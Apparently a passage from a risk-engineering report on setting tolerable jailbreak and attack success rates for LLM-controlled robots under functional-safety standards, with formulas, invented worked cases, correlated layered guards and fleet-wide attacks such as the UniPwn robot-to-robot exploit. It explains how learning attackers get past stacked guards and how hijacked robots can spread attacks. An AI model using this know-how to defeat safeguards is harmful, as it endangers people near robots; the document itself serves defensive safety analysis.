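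A German ethics commission recommended in 2017 that driverless cars should cause less harm than human drivers, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023). Engineers call this a positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) sets a stricter standard by comparing the driverless car with a human-driven, state-of-the-art car, since a new car with automatic braking is harder to beat than the average car on the road. Total harm can fall while risk shifts between groups, for example from passengers to pedestrians. A maker can address this objection by making the comparison separately for each group, but that requires far more data. The comparison also has to include deaths from attacks. If a car crashes half as often as a human driver in ordinary traffic, but attacks cause as many deaths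 as it prevents, it doesn't reduce deaths overall.

Aircraft regulations divide failures into five classes, and Putze and colleagues give the limit for the worst class, catastrophic failures, as one per billion flight hours (10^−9 per hour). Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, a rate of 10^−7 per hour. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 types of failure that could each destroy it, so they allowed each type a hundredth of that rate.

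A serious objection to such a limit is that nobody can observe whether an aircraft meets it, because by Butler and Finelli's calculation the testing would take more than a million years. Aircraft engineers instead measure the failure rates of pumps, sensors and valves, which are high enough to observe, and calculate how often a fatal combination would occur. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method works for parts that wear out but not for software, and aircraft engineers do not put a failure rate for software into the calculation.

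### Random and systematic failures

A relay that has worked ten thousand times may stick the next time because its contacts have worn down. Engineers call this a random hardware failure and can measure its rate on a test bench. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, contrasts it with systematic failure, which follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error. Only changing how the product is designed, made or used can remove such a failure. Software failures are systematic because the same input in the same state always produces the same failure. How often the failure happens therefore depends on how often that input comes up, which differs between users.

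For this reason, IEC 61508 requires software to follow a development process instead of meeting a failure rate. It lists techniques such as design reviews, coding rules, tests and mathematical proofs. At higher SILs, it recommends more of these techniques and recommends them more strongly. A function has to meet both the numerical limits for its hardware and the process requirements for its SIL. If it meets them at different levels, it gets the lower one.

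Critics call this circular, since software counts as SIL 3 if it was developed by a SIL 3 process, whether or not it fails. The standard's defenders can reply that tests can hardly demonstrate the strictest rates either, and that a careful process removes many known kinds of error. Even if both points are true, the software may still not meet the failure rates in the SIL table.

A trained model fits this scheme badly. Its developers don't write down what it should do in each situation, so reviewers have no list of requirements to check it against. Training data added to reduce one risk can change how the model handles another. Many models also seem to fail at random. A language model, for example, can answer the same request differently each time. The Indian edition of TR 5469 describes using random-failure statistics for such systems as relatively new.

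An attack success rate looks like a random failure rate, but it mostly measures systematic failures. A probability of failure on demand is based on the assumption that demands arise independently of whether the safety function is about to fail. For example, people don't open the gate to a robot cell more often when its relay is worn. An attacker, however, looks for requests that the guard fails to stop and repeats them. A guard that stops 97% of attacks in a test therefore can't be rated SIL 1, and its failure rate could be close to 100% a week later.

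### When nothing has broken

A machine can also do harm while every part works as designed. In an example from Putze and colleagues, a driverless car follows a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors only partly detect the ice, so the car does not leave extra distance, and the ice slides off in front of it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of a design rather than a fault. The standard calls its subject "safety of the intended functionality".

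The standard separates the acceptance criterion from the validation target, the test result that would show that the car meets the criterion. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason and may cause a rear-end collision. The criterion is that false braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

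Suppose, for illustration, that drivers in a country cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 2 million km. By the rule of three, a test fleet would have to drive about 6 million km without a false braking to meet the criterion with 95% confidence. If the maker adds a safety factor of two, the distance doubles to 12 million km. The criterion is strict in that most false braking does not end in a collision, but lenient in that it assumes the brake prevents every rear-end collision, which no emergency brake does.

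For more highly automated cars, the same method would require test drives over impractically long distances. Betschinske and colleagues, in work funded by a car supplier, reviewed ways to shorten the tests and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* describes another way to write a criterion, which comes close to an attack success rate. The maker limits how often the car may behave dangerously given certain conditions:

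probability of a dangerous scenario = probability of the conditions × probability of dangerous behaviour under those conditions

If the condition is an attack, the last term is the attack success rate, provided that the test counts dangerous behaviour as success. A limit on that rate would therefore fit easily into the ISO 21448 calculation. The probability of the conditions is again hard to estimate, because traffic statistics cover icy trucks but not new jailbreaks.

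Putze and colleagues also found that ISO 21448 uses the term "hazardous behaviour" without defining it, even though other definitions depend on it. The standard defines an acceptance criterion in terms of harm to people, but also uses "acceptance criterion" for behaviours and events that may not lead to harm. Two makers could therefore each meet a criterion of one event per million hours while one counts injuries and the other counts sudden stops. Attack success rates have the same problem, because testers may count an attack as successful at the level of text, plan or movement.

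UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case rather than setting a number for acceptable risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* explains that, under such criteria, "safe enough" is an argument and not just a number. For example, the maker of a delivery robot might claim that the robot seriously injures pedestrians no more often than a cyclist would. The maker would then have to support that claim with evidence about the robot's speed, weight, braking and software, and explain why the evidence is enough.

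A residual attack success rate of 3% would be one piece of evidence in a safety case. The maker would also have to explain which attackers the test covered, how the tested robot differed from the one on sale, and what happens after an attack succeeds. Because a company has an incentive to find its own safety case convincing, UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. An assessor can find gaps in the argument, but without a fixed limit, two assessors may disagree about whether the same robot is safe enough.

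### AI as part of the protection

In the robot-arm example, the AI might be the thing that needs protection, or it might be the protection itself. TR 5469 treats these cases very differently. It grades the use of AI from level A, where AI is part of a safety function, to level D, where the AI is so well separated that it cannot affect any safety function. It also sorts the technology into three classes:

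| Class | Can developers show that the AI is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Yes, if they add further methods to the existing standards |
| III | No, because no suitable set of methods is known |

At level D, existing standards are sufficient for all three classes. A maker can therefore use any planner, even one that is easy to manipulate, if a conventional safety function keeps people safe whatever the planner does. At the other levels, TR 5469 identifies no known way for Class III systems to meet safety requirements.

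TR 5469 mentions that deep learning models probably fall in Class II or III, and a large language model that judges plans very likely belongs in Class III. A language-model guard such as RoboGuard would then get no formal credit as a safety function, even if it stopped 99.9% of attacks. That seems too strict, because a guard that blocks most attacks reduces how often the force limiter or the emergency stop has to act. TR 5469 recognises this kind of contribution at level C, where an AI may change how often the machine needs its safety system, but it gives no method for calculating how much credit a Class III guard should get there.

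TR 5469 dates from January 2024 and contains no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts, with requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the first part, specifies that developers should use that part with the existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project listing shows that the third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The British standards body BSI describes that part's scope as including "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety, which does not suggest a numerical limit on attacks.

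### What the standards require about attacks

Engineers have traditionally kept safety, which deals with faults and accidents, apart from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, argue that the two converge in robots, since a laser pulse from an attacker and an unlucky reflection can blind a sensor in the same way. The safety standards take account of this to very different degrees:

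| Standard | Treatment of deliberate attack |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Engineers must consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis. If an attack is foreseeable, they should analyse the threat with the help of security standards |
| ISO 26262 | Safety and cybersecurity teams must exchange information. The attacks themselves belong to ISO/SAE 21434 |
| ISO 13849 | Left to separate guidance on the security of machinery |
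| ISO 10218:2025 | Includes cybersecurity requirements where a threat could affect the robot's safety |
| ISO 21448 | Covers foreseeable misuse, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse |
| UL 4600 | The maker needs a security plan, but the details come from other standards |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes attacks on AI models and possible defences, without requirements |

TR 5469 has no binding requirements, so it is less of a decisive break with the old separation than Feng and colleagues suggest, but its advice is practical. It recommends assessing how an attack would affect safety before choosing a defence, because the danger depends heavily on the sensors and other systems around the model. It also accepts that a maker may sometimes leave out protection if an attack could hurt only the attacker. This might apply to a person who lives alone and jailbreaks a household robot, but not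 when they have visitors, who could also be hurt.

ISO 21448's boundary between foreseeable misuse and deliberate abuse is harder to apply to robots that take spoken instructions. If a child tells a delivery robot to race across the road and it obeys, that looks like foreseeable misuse, which the maker has to consider. But the same result looks like deliberate abuse, which the standard excludes, if a teenager gets it with a jailbreak copied from the internet. A security team that looks only for intruders could also miss the jailbreak, because the teenager has not broken into any computer. Then neither the safety team nor the security team would have tested for it, although it is as dangerous as the child's instruction.

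## How can an attack success rate be turned into a rate of injury?

To compare an attack success rate with the limits in safety standards, a robot maker has to estimate how often people attack the robot and how often a successful attack hurts somebody. The formula is simple, but hardly anyone has these estimates for robots.

### The formula and its inverse

The calculation has three inputs:

- **a** is the number of attack campaigns per robot per year. A campaign is everything one attacker does to reach one goal, including repeated attempts.
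- **p** is the chance that a campaign succeeds with the defences on.
- **h** is harm given success, the probability that a successful attack ends in injury. The examples below count only serious injuries.

Multiplying them gives the rate of injury:

serious injuries per robot-year = a × p × h

If T is the tolerable rate, the highest acceptable success rate is:

p = T ÷ (a × h)

A result above 1 means that the robot would meet the target even if every campaign succeeded.

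The success rate per attempt is too low a value for p if attackers try more than once. Measuring p at one stage and h from another also distorts the estimate. In the *AGENTSAFE* tests, Grok-2 produced complete harmful plans almost five times as often as the simulated robot carried them out. A maker who took p from the plans and estimated h from how often a harmful movement injures someone would overstate the risk by the same factor.

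### Three invented cases

Suppose the tolerable rate is one serious injury per 100,000 robot-years. At that rate, a maker with 100,000 robots in use would expect one such injury a year. The values of a and h in the table are invented.

| Robot | a | h | Highest acceptable p | Injuries per 100,000 robot-years if p is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory arm | 0.001 | 0.001 | No limit | 0.003 |
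| Home humanoid | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1% | 3 |
| Home humanoid attacked once a year | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05% | 60 |

The arm meets the target even if every attack succeeds, because attackers rarely reach it and the fence keeps people away from it. At a 3% attack success rate, the humanoid's injury rate is three times the target if someone attacks it once in 20 years and 60 times the target if someone attacks it every year.

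A lower limit is also harder to verify. By the rule of three, it would take 299 test campaigns without a successful attack to support a limit of 1%, and about 6,000 to support one of 0.05%.

The tolerable injury rate T has to cover accidents as well as attacks. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a humanoid that malfunctioned at a public demonstration in Chengdu and injured an elderly spectator, with no attacker involved. If accidents account for half of T, every limit on p is halved.

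### Which input governs the answer?

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error has an equally large effect wherever it occurs. For the home humanoid with a limit of 1%, the limit changes as follows:

| Input | Limit on p if the input is ten times lower | Limit on p if the input is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year (a) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harm given success (h) | 10% | 0.1% |
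| Tolerable rate (T) | 0.1% | 10% |

The factory arm has a larger margin. If either a or h were ten times higher, the arm would still just meet the target even if every attack succeeded. If both were ten times higher, the highest acceptable attack success rate would be 10%.

Most of the uncertainty in the injury rate usually comes from a, because the number of attacks could rise a hundredfold in the week after someone publishes a working jailbreak. The other inputs are better known. A few hundred tests can measure p fairly well for a given attacker, and the maker knows how heavy, fast and strong the robot is.

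Harm given success, h, also varies with the situation. Ma and colleagues point out that small differences in posture, contact or material can make the same action safe or dangerous. h is therefore an average over many situations, and an attacker can pick the worst one. The humanoid's h of 0.02 might combine a 20% chance that someone is within reach with a 10% chance that the movement seriously injures them. An attacker who waits until someone is within reach raises h to 0.1, which lowers the limit on p from 1% to 0.2%.

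*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) compared attacks at random moments with attacks timed by the malware in simulated driving, and found that timing was critical for causing hazards. When the malware timed the attacks, it forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs.

An attacker who controls the robot directly can try to cause an injury rather than wait for one. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a demonstration in which a security researcher took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and made it rush at a reporter, swinging its fist. For an attack like that, an h of 2% would probably be much too low.

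### Why 3% is not a probability of failure on demand

The SIL table does not remove the need to estimate a, even though an attack success rate of 3% looks like a probability of failure on demand in the SIL 1 band. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) makes a similar comparison between an attack success rate and a safety standard. Stress tests of a guardrail for vehicles raised the attack success rate by less than 5%, and the paper concludes that this complies with ISO 26262's requirement that safety-critical systems degrade gracefully. But ISO 26262 grades a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and a small rise in attack success measures none of these.

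A guard can fail far more often than its attack success rate if the attacker can repeat whatever works. Over 1,000 demands, a relay with a 3% failure rate fails about 30 times. An attacker who tries different requests on a guard with the same rate needs about 33 attempts on average to find one that works. If that request keeps working and nobody repairs the guard, the other 967 attempts also succeed, and the guard fails on about 97% of its demands.

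The attacker also chooses the kind of demand, and a safeguard's probability of failure can depend on that choice. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on small, old text models. One of them, a filter for improbable strings of words, blocked every harmful prompt with a machine-generated suffix but none of the 100 attack prompts written in fluent sentences.

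The best safeguard was a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers. The attack success rate against it was 3% for the main attack, but 19% for an attack in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, even though the second attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget. A robot maker who put 3% into the formula would underestimate the injuries from the second attacker by a factor of six.

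Failure rates from ordinary use are even less suitable. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns illustrative reliabilities to the safety layers of a caregiver robot. The layer that checks whether the robot is working within its intended conditions is given 90%, assuming nobody is attacking. The same paper cites tests in which language models without such a layer missed 12.24% of requests outside their domain in ordinary use, and 70.72% when the requests were disguised.

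The comparison with a relay is reasonable for people who aren't trying to beat the guard, such as children who shout whatever comes to mind at a delivery robot. Their requests don't depend on the guard's weaknesses, so a 3% failure rate measured on a representative sample of those requests should roughly hold after deployment.

### Do two guards multiply?

Two guards that each miss 3% of attacks together miss only 0.09% (0.03 × 0.03) if they fail independently. For guards whose failures may be correlated, Alotaibi and Ahmed give a general formula, which applies when both check the same input:

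share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each guard misses, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. For two guards at 3%:

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that both guards miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 0.38% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 3% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the combined rate about four times as high as under independence. The home humanoid with a limit of 1% could tolerate a correlation of about 0.3.

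Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked safeguards in combination. In one test, they left out the strong classifier because it blocked so many attacks that the effect of the others was hard to see. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against the remaining six together. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted about 14%. A more careful prediction, which counted only the harmful requests that had beaten every safeguard separately, gave 47% and was still too low. In all four pairs they tested, the two safeguards together did no better than the stronger one alone.

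Much of the correlation arose because some harmful requests easily got past the underlying model whatever safeguard was used, so safeguards that worked in quite different ways still failed on the same requests. All seven safeguards together also refused 83% of harmless prompts in one test set, compared with 8% for the model alone. A robot's safeguards may behave differently, but they can also share weaknesses. For instance, two safeguards that rely on the same map of a room will both fail if an attacker corrupts the map.

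An attacker who learns can defeat even guards with unrelated weaknesses. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, compares two kinds of attacker. One makes a fresh, independent attempt each time and has to beat all the guards at once. The other finds a way past one guard, keeps it, and moves on to the next. For n guards that each miss a share p, the learning attacker needs on average about:

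n × (1 − p) ÷ p attempts

| Guards that each miss 3% | Average attempts, no learning | Average attempts, with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 32 |
| 2 | about 1,100 | 65 |
| 3 | about 37,000 | 97 |

The first row differs by one because the formula counts only failed attempts. Each extra guard multiplies the number of attempts needed by 33 if the attacker doesn't learn, but adds only about 32 attempts if the attacker does. To learn, the attacker must be able to tell which guard stopped an attempt, so a robot that gives the same refusal whatever the reason would make learning harder.

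Lohn is still fairly optimistic about layers, because every failed attempt is also a chance to catch the attacker. If the operator detects 5% of attempts and stops the attacker whenever it detects one, Lohn's formula gives a 3.6% chance of getting past two guards undetected. This estimate is too low because the formula uses the average number of attempts, and some lucky attackers need far fewer. Including them raises the chance to about 15%. By the same calculation, the humanoid would need five such guards to get below its 1% limit. The operator can't detect attempts by an owner who practises on an offline robot.

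### Attempts to join attacks and safety targets

The closest published precedent comes from the chemical industry. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) adds cyberattacks to the faults counted in layers of protection analysis, the method used for the robot arm in the previous section. The method normally assumes that a plant's control system and its safety system fail independently. *Cyber LOPA* drops that assumption for attacks because the two systems exchange data, and an intruder in one can reach the other through that connection.

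The researchers' example is a reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people, with a target of at most one overflow in a million years. Without considering attacks, they calculated that the safety system could fail at most once in 113 demands and still meet that target. They then assumed a 0.3% chance that a direct attack disables the safety system and a 4.26% chance that an intruder reaches it through the control system, which lowered the limit to one failure in 500 demands. Both limits fall within safety integrity level (SIL) 2, so an engineer who looked only at the SIL would miss the difference.

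In the same model, if direct attacks on the safety system succeed more than about 0.67% of the time, even a safety system that never breaks down will miss the target, so better hardware can't help. A robot's emergency stop would have a similar limit if an attacker could reach it through the same network as the planner.

These results depend on estimates, such as a 10% chance of guessing a password. The researchers based these estimates on their own break-in tests and a public database of software flaws, and they acknowledge that no agreed data of this kind exist. When they raised the chance of a direct attack by 0.1 percentage points, the required reliability changed by about 15% in a secure design and by about 80% near the point where no design works.

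Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI use essentially the same formula as the one above for AI models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They multiply how often an attack begins by the chance that all its steps succeed and by the resulting harm. They calculate the frequency from the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. They also describe the inverse calculation, in which a developer starts from a risk threshold, works out how strong the safeguards must be, and measures whether they are that strong. So far they have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks, with damage in dollars.

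*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper, separates two effects of AI on attackers. "Volume uplift" means they launch more attacks, and "efficacy uplift" means a larger share of those attacks succeeds. A published jailbreak for a robot could do both. If it raised both a and p tenfold, injuries would rise a hundredfold. Murray and colleagues admit that their model doesn't yet link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although an easier target should attract more attackers.

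A better safeguard can lower the number of attempted attacks (a) as well as the share that succeed (p). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from how long it takes to get around a safeguard and how many people would be willing to spend that time. If jailbreaking a household robot takes two weeks instead of ten minutes, most people who are only trying it out of boredom will give up.

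The published work on robots goes less far. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) varied the attack rate on a mobile robot from 0.3 to 1.0 and found that the robot performed worse as the rate rose. A defence improved performance at every attack rate but did not remove the decline, so the frequency of attacks still matters when a defence is in place, as the formula implies. However, the study measured how well the robot navigated and explored, not how often anyone would be hurt.

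### How often do people attack machines?

The best counts come from industry. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 publicly known cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count covers factories, transport, building automation and critical infrastructure, and "physical consequences" includes a halted production line. Most of the attackers were ransomware gangs, who want money and usually have no interest in hurting anyone. Attacks by states and political activists, who more often want physical damage, doubled to 14. In one case, jamming satellite positioning signals made a container ship run aground in the Red Sea.

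Ginter and colleagues say their count is certainly too low, and they expect attacks to increase again in 2026 and 2027. Ginter's employer, Waterfall Security Solutions, sells protection against such attacks, but the three publish their list of incidents so that others can check it. In an outside commentary, *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025* (2026), Dale Peterson calls the number of incidents very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

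Using those 57 attacks to estimate a would be a mistake because they all succeeded. Their number already reflects how well the defences worked, so multiplying it by p would count the defences twice. If defences stopped 97% of attempts, 57 successes would mean about 1,900 attempts. The count is also per site or company, not per robot.

Evidence about robots is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a serious flaw in industrial robots. When the flaw became public, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting it. That fits a low value of a for the factory arm, though attackers had only just learned of the flaw. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, strangers took over the cameras and controls of Ecovacs robot vacuums in homes in several American cities. A robot vacuum can do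 little physical harm, but the same kind of attacker might try to take over a humanoid robot.

Past frequencies may also be a poor guide because attacking a robot used to take expertise. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which an AI agent, guided by people, was given three consumer robots and little more than their product names. It found 38 vulnerabilities. From one robotic lawnmower, it reached the manufacturer's server and confirmed that it could command any of 267 connected machines. IOActive sells security assessments of robots, so it has an interest in alarming their makers, but the flaws were basic, such as the same password on every lawnmower.

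None of these intrusions required a jailbreak, so a low jailbreak rate would not have prevented them. A maker therefore has to calculate a × p × h for each route of attack and add up the results. Suppose the home humanoid just meets its 1% limit for jailbreaks, which uses up the allowance of one injury per 100,000 robot-years. If intruders also take over one robot in 1,000 each year through an open network connection, and h is again 0.02, these takeovers add two injuries per 100,000 robot-years.

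### If nobody can know the attack frequency

A sceptic may object that the calculation is useless because a is unknowable. Cox's criticism of threat estimates supports this objection, and *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) applies that criticism to cybersecurity, where attackers also respond to what the defender does. Tantawy and colleagues partly agree. They write that a company can estimate attacks by insiders from the number of employees with access, but can't accurately estimate attacks from the rest of the world.

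One approach is to use ranges instead of single estimates. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, then have a computer draw values from those ranges many times to see how the risk varies. In a small check of such judgments, they asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he disputed all three. But the check involved only one expert, and cybersecurity has far more recorded attacks than robotics.

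Ranges can change the answer considerably. Suppose the maker of the home humanoid is 90% sure that a is within a factor of ten of 0.05, and equally sure that h is within a factor of ten of 0.02. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the limit on p depends on what the maker wants to achieve:

| Aim | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|
| The middle estimate meets the target | 1% |
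| The average over all estimates meets the target | about 0.14% |
| 95% confidence of meeting the target | about 0.04% |

Averaging over the possible rates gives a stricter limit than using the middle estimate, because a rate ten times higher than that estimate adds far more injuries than a rate ten times lower removes. A maker who uses only best guesses will therefore tend to choose too lenient a limit. With better data on attacks, the maker might be able to relax the strictest limit without changing the robot.

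Another reply is to set a to 1, which assumes that an attack will come. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the engineer ignores how likely each failure is and rates a system by its worst possible outcome. Setting a to 1 still keeps p and h in the calculation. The humanoid then needs an attack success rate of at most 0.05%, and the fenced arm, which had no limit before, needs at most 1%. This may waste money on an arm that nobody attacks, but it suits cases where the attacker is a determined expert whose plans the maker can't predict. It is not cautious enough when a is really greater than 1. The delivery robot that passers-by try to manipulate twenty times a day faces 7,300 attempts a year. If each attempt counts as a campaign and h is only 0.001, the robot would need a success rate of at most about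 one in 730,000.

Makers can also compare designs without estimating the absolute risk. If two robots would attract the same attacks, a cancels out and only p × h matters. Suppose one humanoid has a p of 3% and weak motors that give it an h of 0.002, and another has a p of 1% and an h of 0.02. The first would injure people less than a third as often, although attacks on it succeed three times as often. This comparison is enough for a buyer who has already decided to get one of the two, but a regulator deciding whether to allow either would still need an estimate of the absolute risk.

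## How much weight should rare and very severe outcomes get?

At the tolerable rate used in the previous section, a maker with 100,000 robots can expect an average of one serious injury a year. That average could come from separate incidents, or from a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that a single attack injures 1,000 people, with no injuries in any other year. The largest possible loss is much greater in the second case.

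The formula a × p × h gives the same result whether attacks succeed on robots separately or on the whole fleet at once. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being successfully attacked (a × p), and 1% of successful attacks seriously injure someone (h). If the attacks are separate, about 100 succeed each year and cause about one serious injury. If they happen together, an attack succeeds on all 100,000 robots about once in 1,000 years and seriously injures about 1,000 people.

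Accident records can't reveal the danger either. A fleet exposed only to the single large attack has a 99% chance of going ten years without an injury, so it will usually look safer than the fleet with separate incidents. By the rule of three, showing that the yearly chance of such an attack is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one.

### How one attack reaches many robots

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several machines or parts that should fail independently. For example, two pumps on the same power supply both stop in a power cut. A software flaw can cause this kind of failure because every copy of the program contains it, whereas worn parts usually fail one at a time. Madhok's *Insuring physical AI* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026, so a recall can already involve thousands of machines without any attacker.

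A fleet-wide attack exploits something the robots share, such as a planner, an update server or a control network. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a planner will probably work on the others, but someone still has to deliver it to each robot. An attacker who controls the update server can use it to send tampered software to the whole fleet. A shared control network creates a similar risk. For example, IOActive could command 267 machines through a lawnmower manufacturer's server.

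Robots can also pass an attack on to each other. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on robots from the Chinese company Unitree. It gave anyone within Bluetooth range complete control of the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. An infected robot could then automatically find and take over other Unitree robots nearby. Makris told IEEE Spectrum, in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), that an attacker might gain control of a large number of robots this way.

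The common cause was a set of secret keys that Unitree had built into every unit. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, explain that such keys protect nothing once somebody extracts them from one robot. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice about the flaw from the security group AHA!, describes how an attacker might take over a police robot during a hostage situation and walk it towards other robots to take them over too. The published demonstration only restarted a robot.

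Unitree was slow to fix the flaw. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, and in July it indicated that this might take years. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not removed the flaw.

In August 2026, Paganini reported in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the researcher Olivier Laflamme had found new flaws in the G1 that also let one robot attack the next. An attacker could switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kg. Unitree blocked part of the attack within about two months, but the flaws in the robot's own software are harder to fix. Laflamme tested the attack on only two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far it would spread in a warehouse.

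*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) models this kind of spread as an epidemic. Suppose an infected robot takes over one neighbour a minute on average. If the operator isolates every infected robot after 30 seconds, each infects 0.5 others, and the average outbreak ends at two robots (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If isolation takes 54 seconds, each infects 0.9 others, and the average outbreak reaches ten. If it takes longer than a minute, the attack can spread through every robot within reach. The paper proposes a target of at most one further robot infected within 30 seconds, but current designs have no coordinated way to isolate infected robots.

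### Curves of frequency and number

Regulators of chemical plants have long had to deal with accidents that kill many people at once. A limit on each person's risk doesn't cover this, because it is the same whether neighbours die together or years apart. Engineers therefore draw a frequency-number curve, which shows how often accidents kill N or more people, for every value of N. A criterion line sets the limit:

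yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths ≤ C ÷ N^α

C is the highest allowed frequency of accidents with at least one death. If α is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, which engineers call risk-neutral. If α is 2, they must be 100 times rarer, which is risk-averse.

The Dutch line for industrial sites has a C of 0.001 and an α of 2, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*. Britain's HSE set only one point in 2001, which was that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extends that point to accidents of other sizes with an α of 1, which gives a C of 0.01.

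| Deaths in one accident | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

If one in ten of the serious injuries in the two robot fleets is fatal, separate incidents kill one person every ten years, while the single large attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100. Both risks are 10 times the British limit. The separate incidents are 100 times the Dutch limit, and the large attack is 10,000 times the Dutch limit. Whether the large attack counts as worse therefore depends on the slope of the line.

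Neither line was meant for robots. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit risks other than those from major industrial sites, and a robot fleet may be spread across hundreds of cities. The limit also depends on whether it is set per site or per company. TU Delft shows that the Dutch value of C comes from dividing a national allowance among 1,000 independent sites. If the allowance were divided among ten robot makers instead, the same formula would give each maker a limit 100 times higher.

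*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that FN-lines, which limit how often accidents may kill a given number of people or more, can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. For example, a fleet whose accidents kill between one and 100 people could stay just within the British limit at every size and pass, even though it causes an average of about 0.05 deaths a year. A fleet whose only possible accident kills exactly 100 people, at twice the permitted frequency, would fail with an average of 0.02 deaths a year. Evans and Verlander would instead assign a harm to each size of accident and minimise the average harm.

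### The average of the worst years

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 1%. For the large attack, a typical run of 1,000 years has one year with 1,000 injuries and 999 with none. The worst 1% is ten of those years, which average 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 injuries. The table compares the two fleets, assuming that separate incidents are independent.

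| Average number of serious injuries in | Separate incidents | One large attack |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 1 | 1 |
| The worst 1% of years | 4.4 | 100 |
| The worst 0.1% of years | 5.7 | 1,000 |

Plain value at risk, the number of injuries that 99% of years don't exceed, would be misleading here. It is four for separate incidents but zero for the large attack, because the attack happens in fewer than 1% of years.

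Conditional value at risk avoids that mistake, but someone still has to choose what percentage of the worst years to average. Choosing 0.1% instead of 1% makes the result for the large attack ten times higher. The result also depends on the estimated probability of that attack. If the true chance is 1 in 100 a year, the average for the worst 1% of years is 1,000 injuries instead of 100.

### Should disasters get extra weight?

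Opponents of extra weight argue that each life counts equally, however many other people die in the same accident. Suppose a regulator values the harm of N injuries in one event as N^α, and an attack that injures 1,000 people is expected once every 1,000 years. With an α of 1.2, preventing that attack is worth as much as preventing about four separate injuries a year. With an α of 2, it is worth as much as preventing 1,000 a year. On a fixed budget, the regulator might then choose to prevent the attack, which injures one person a year on average, instead of preventing several separate injuries a year.

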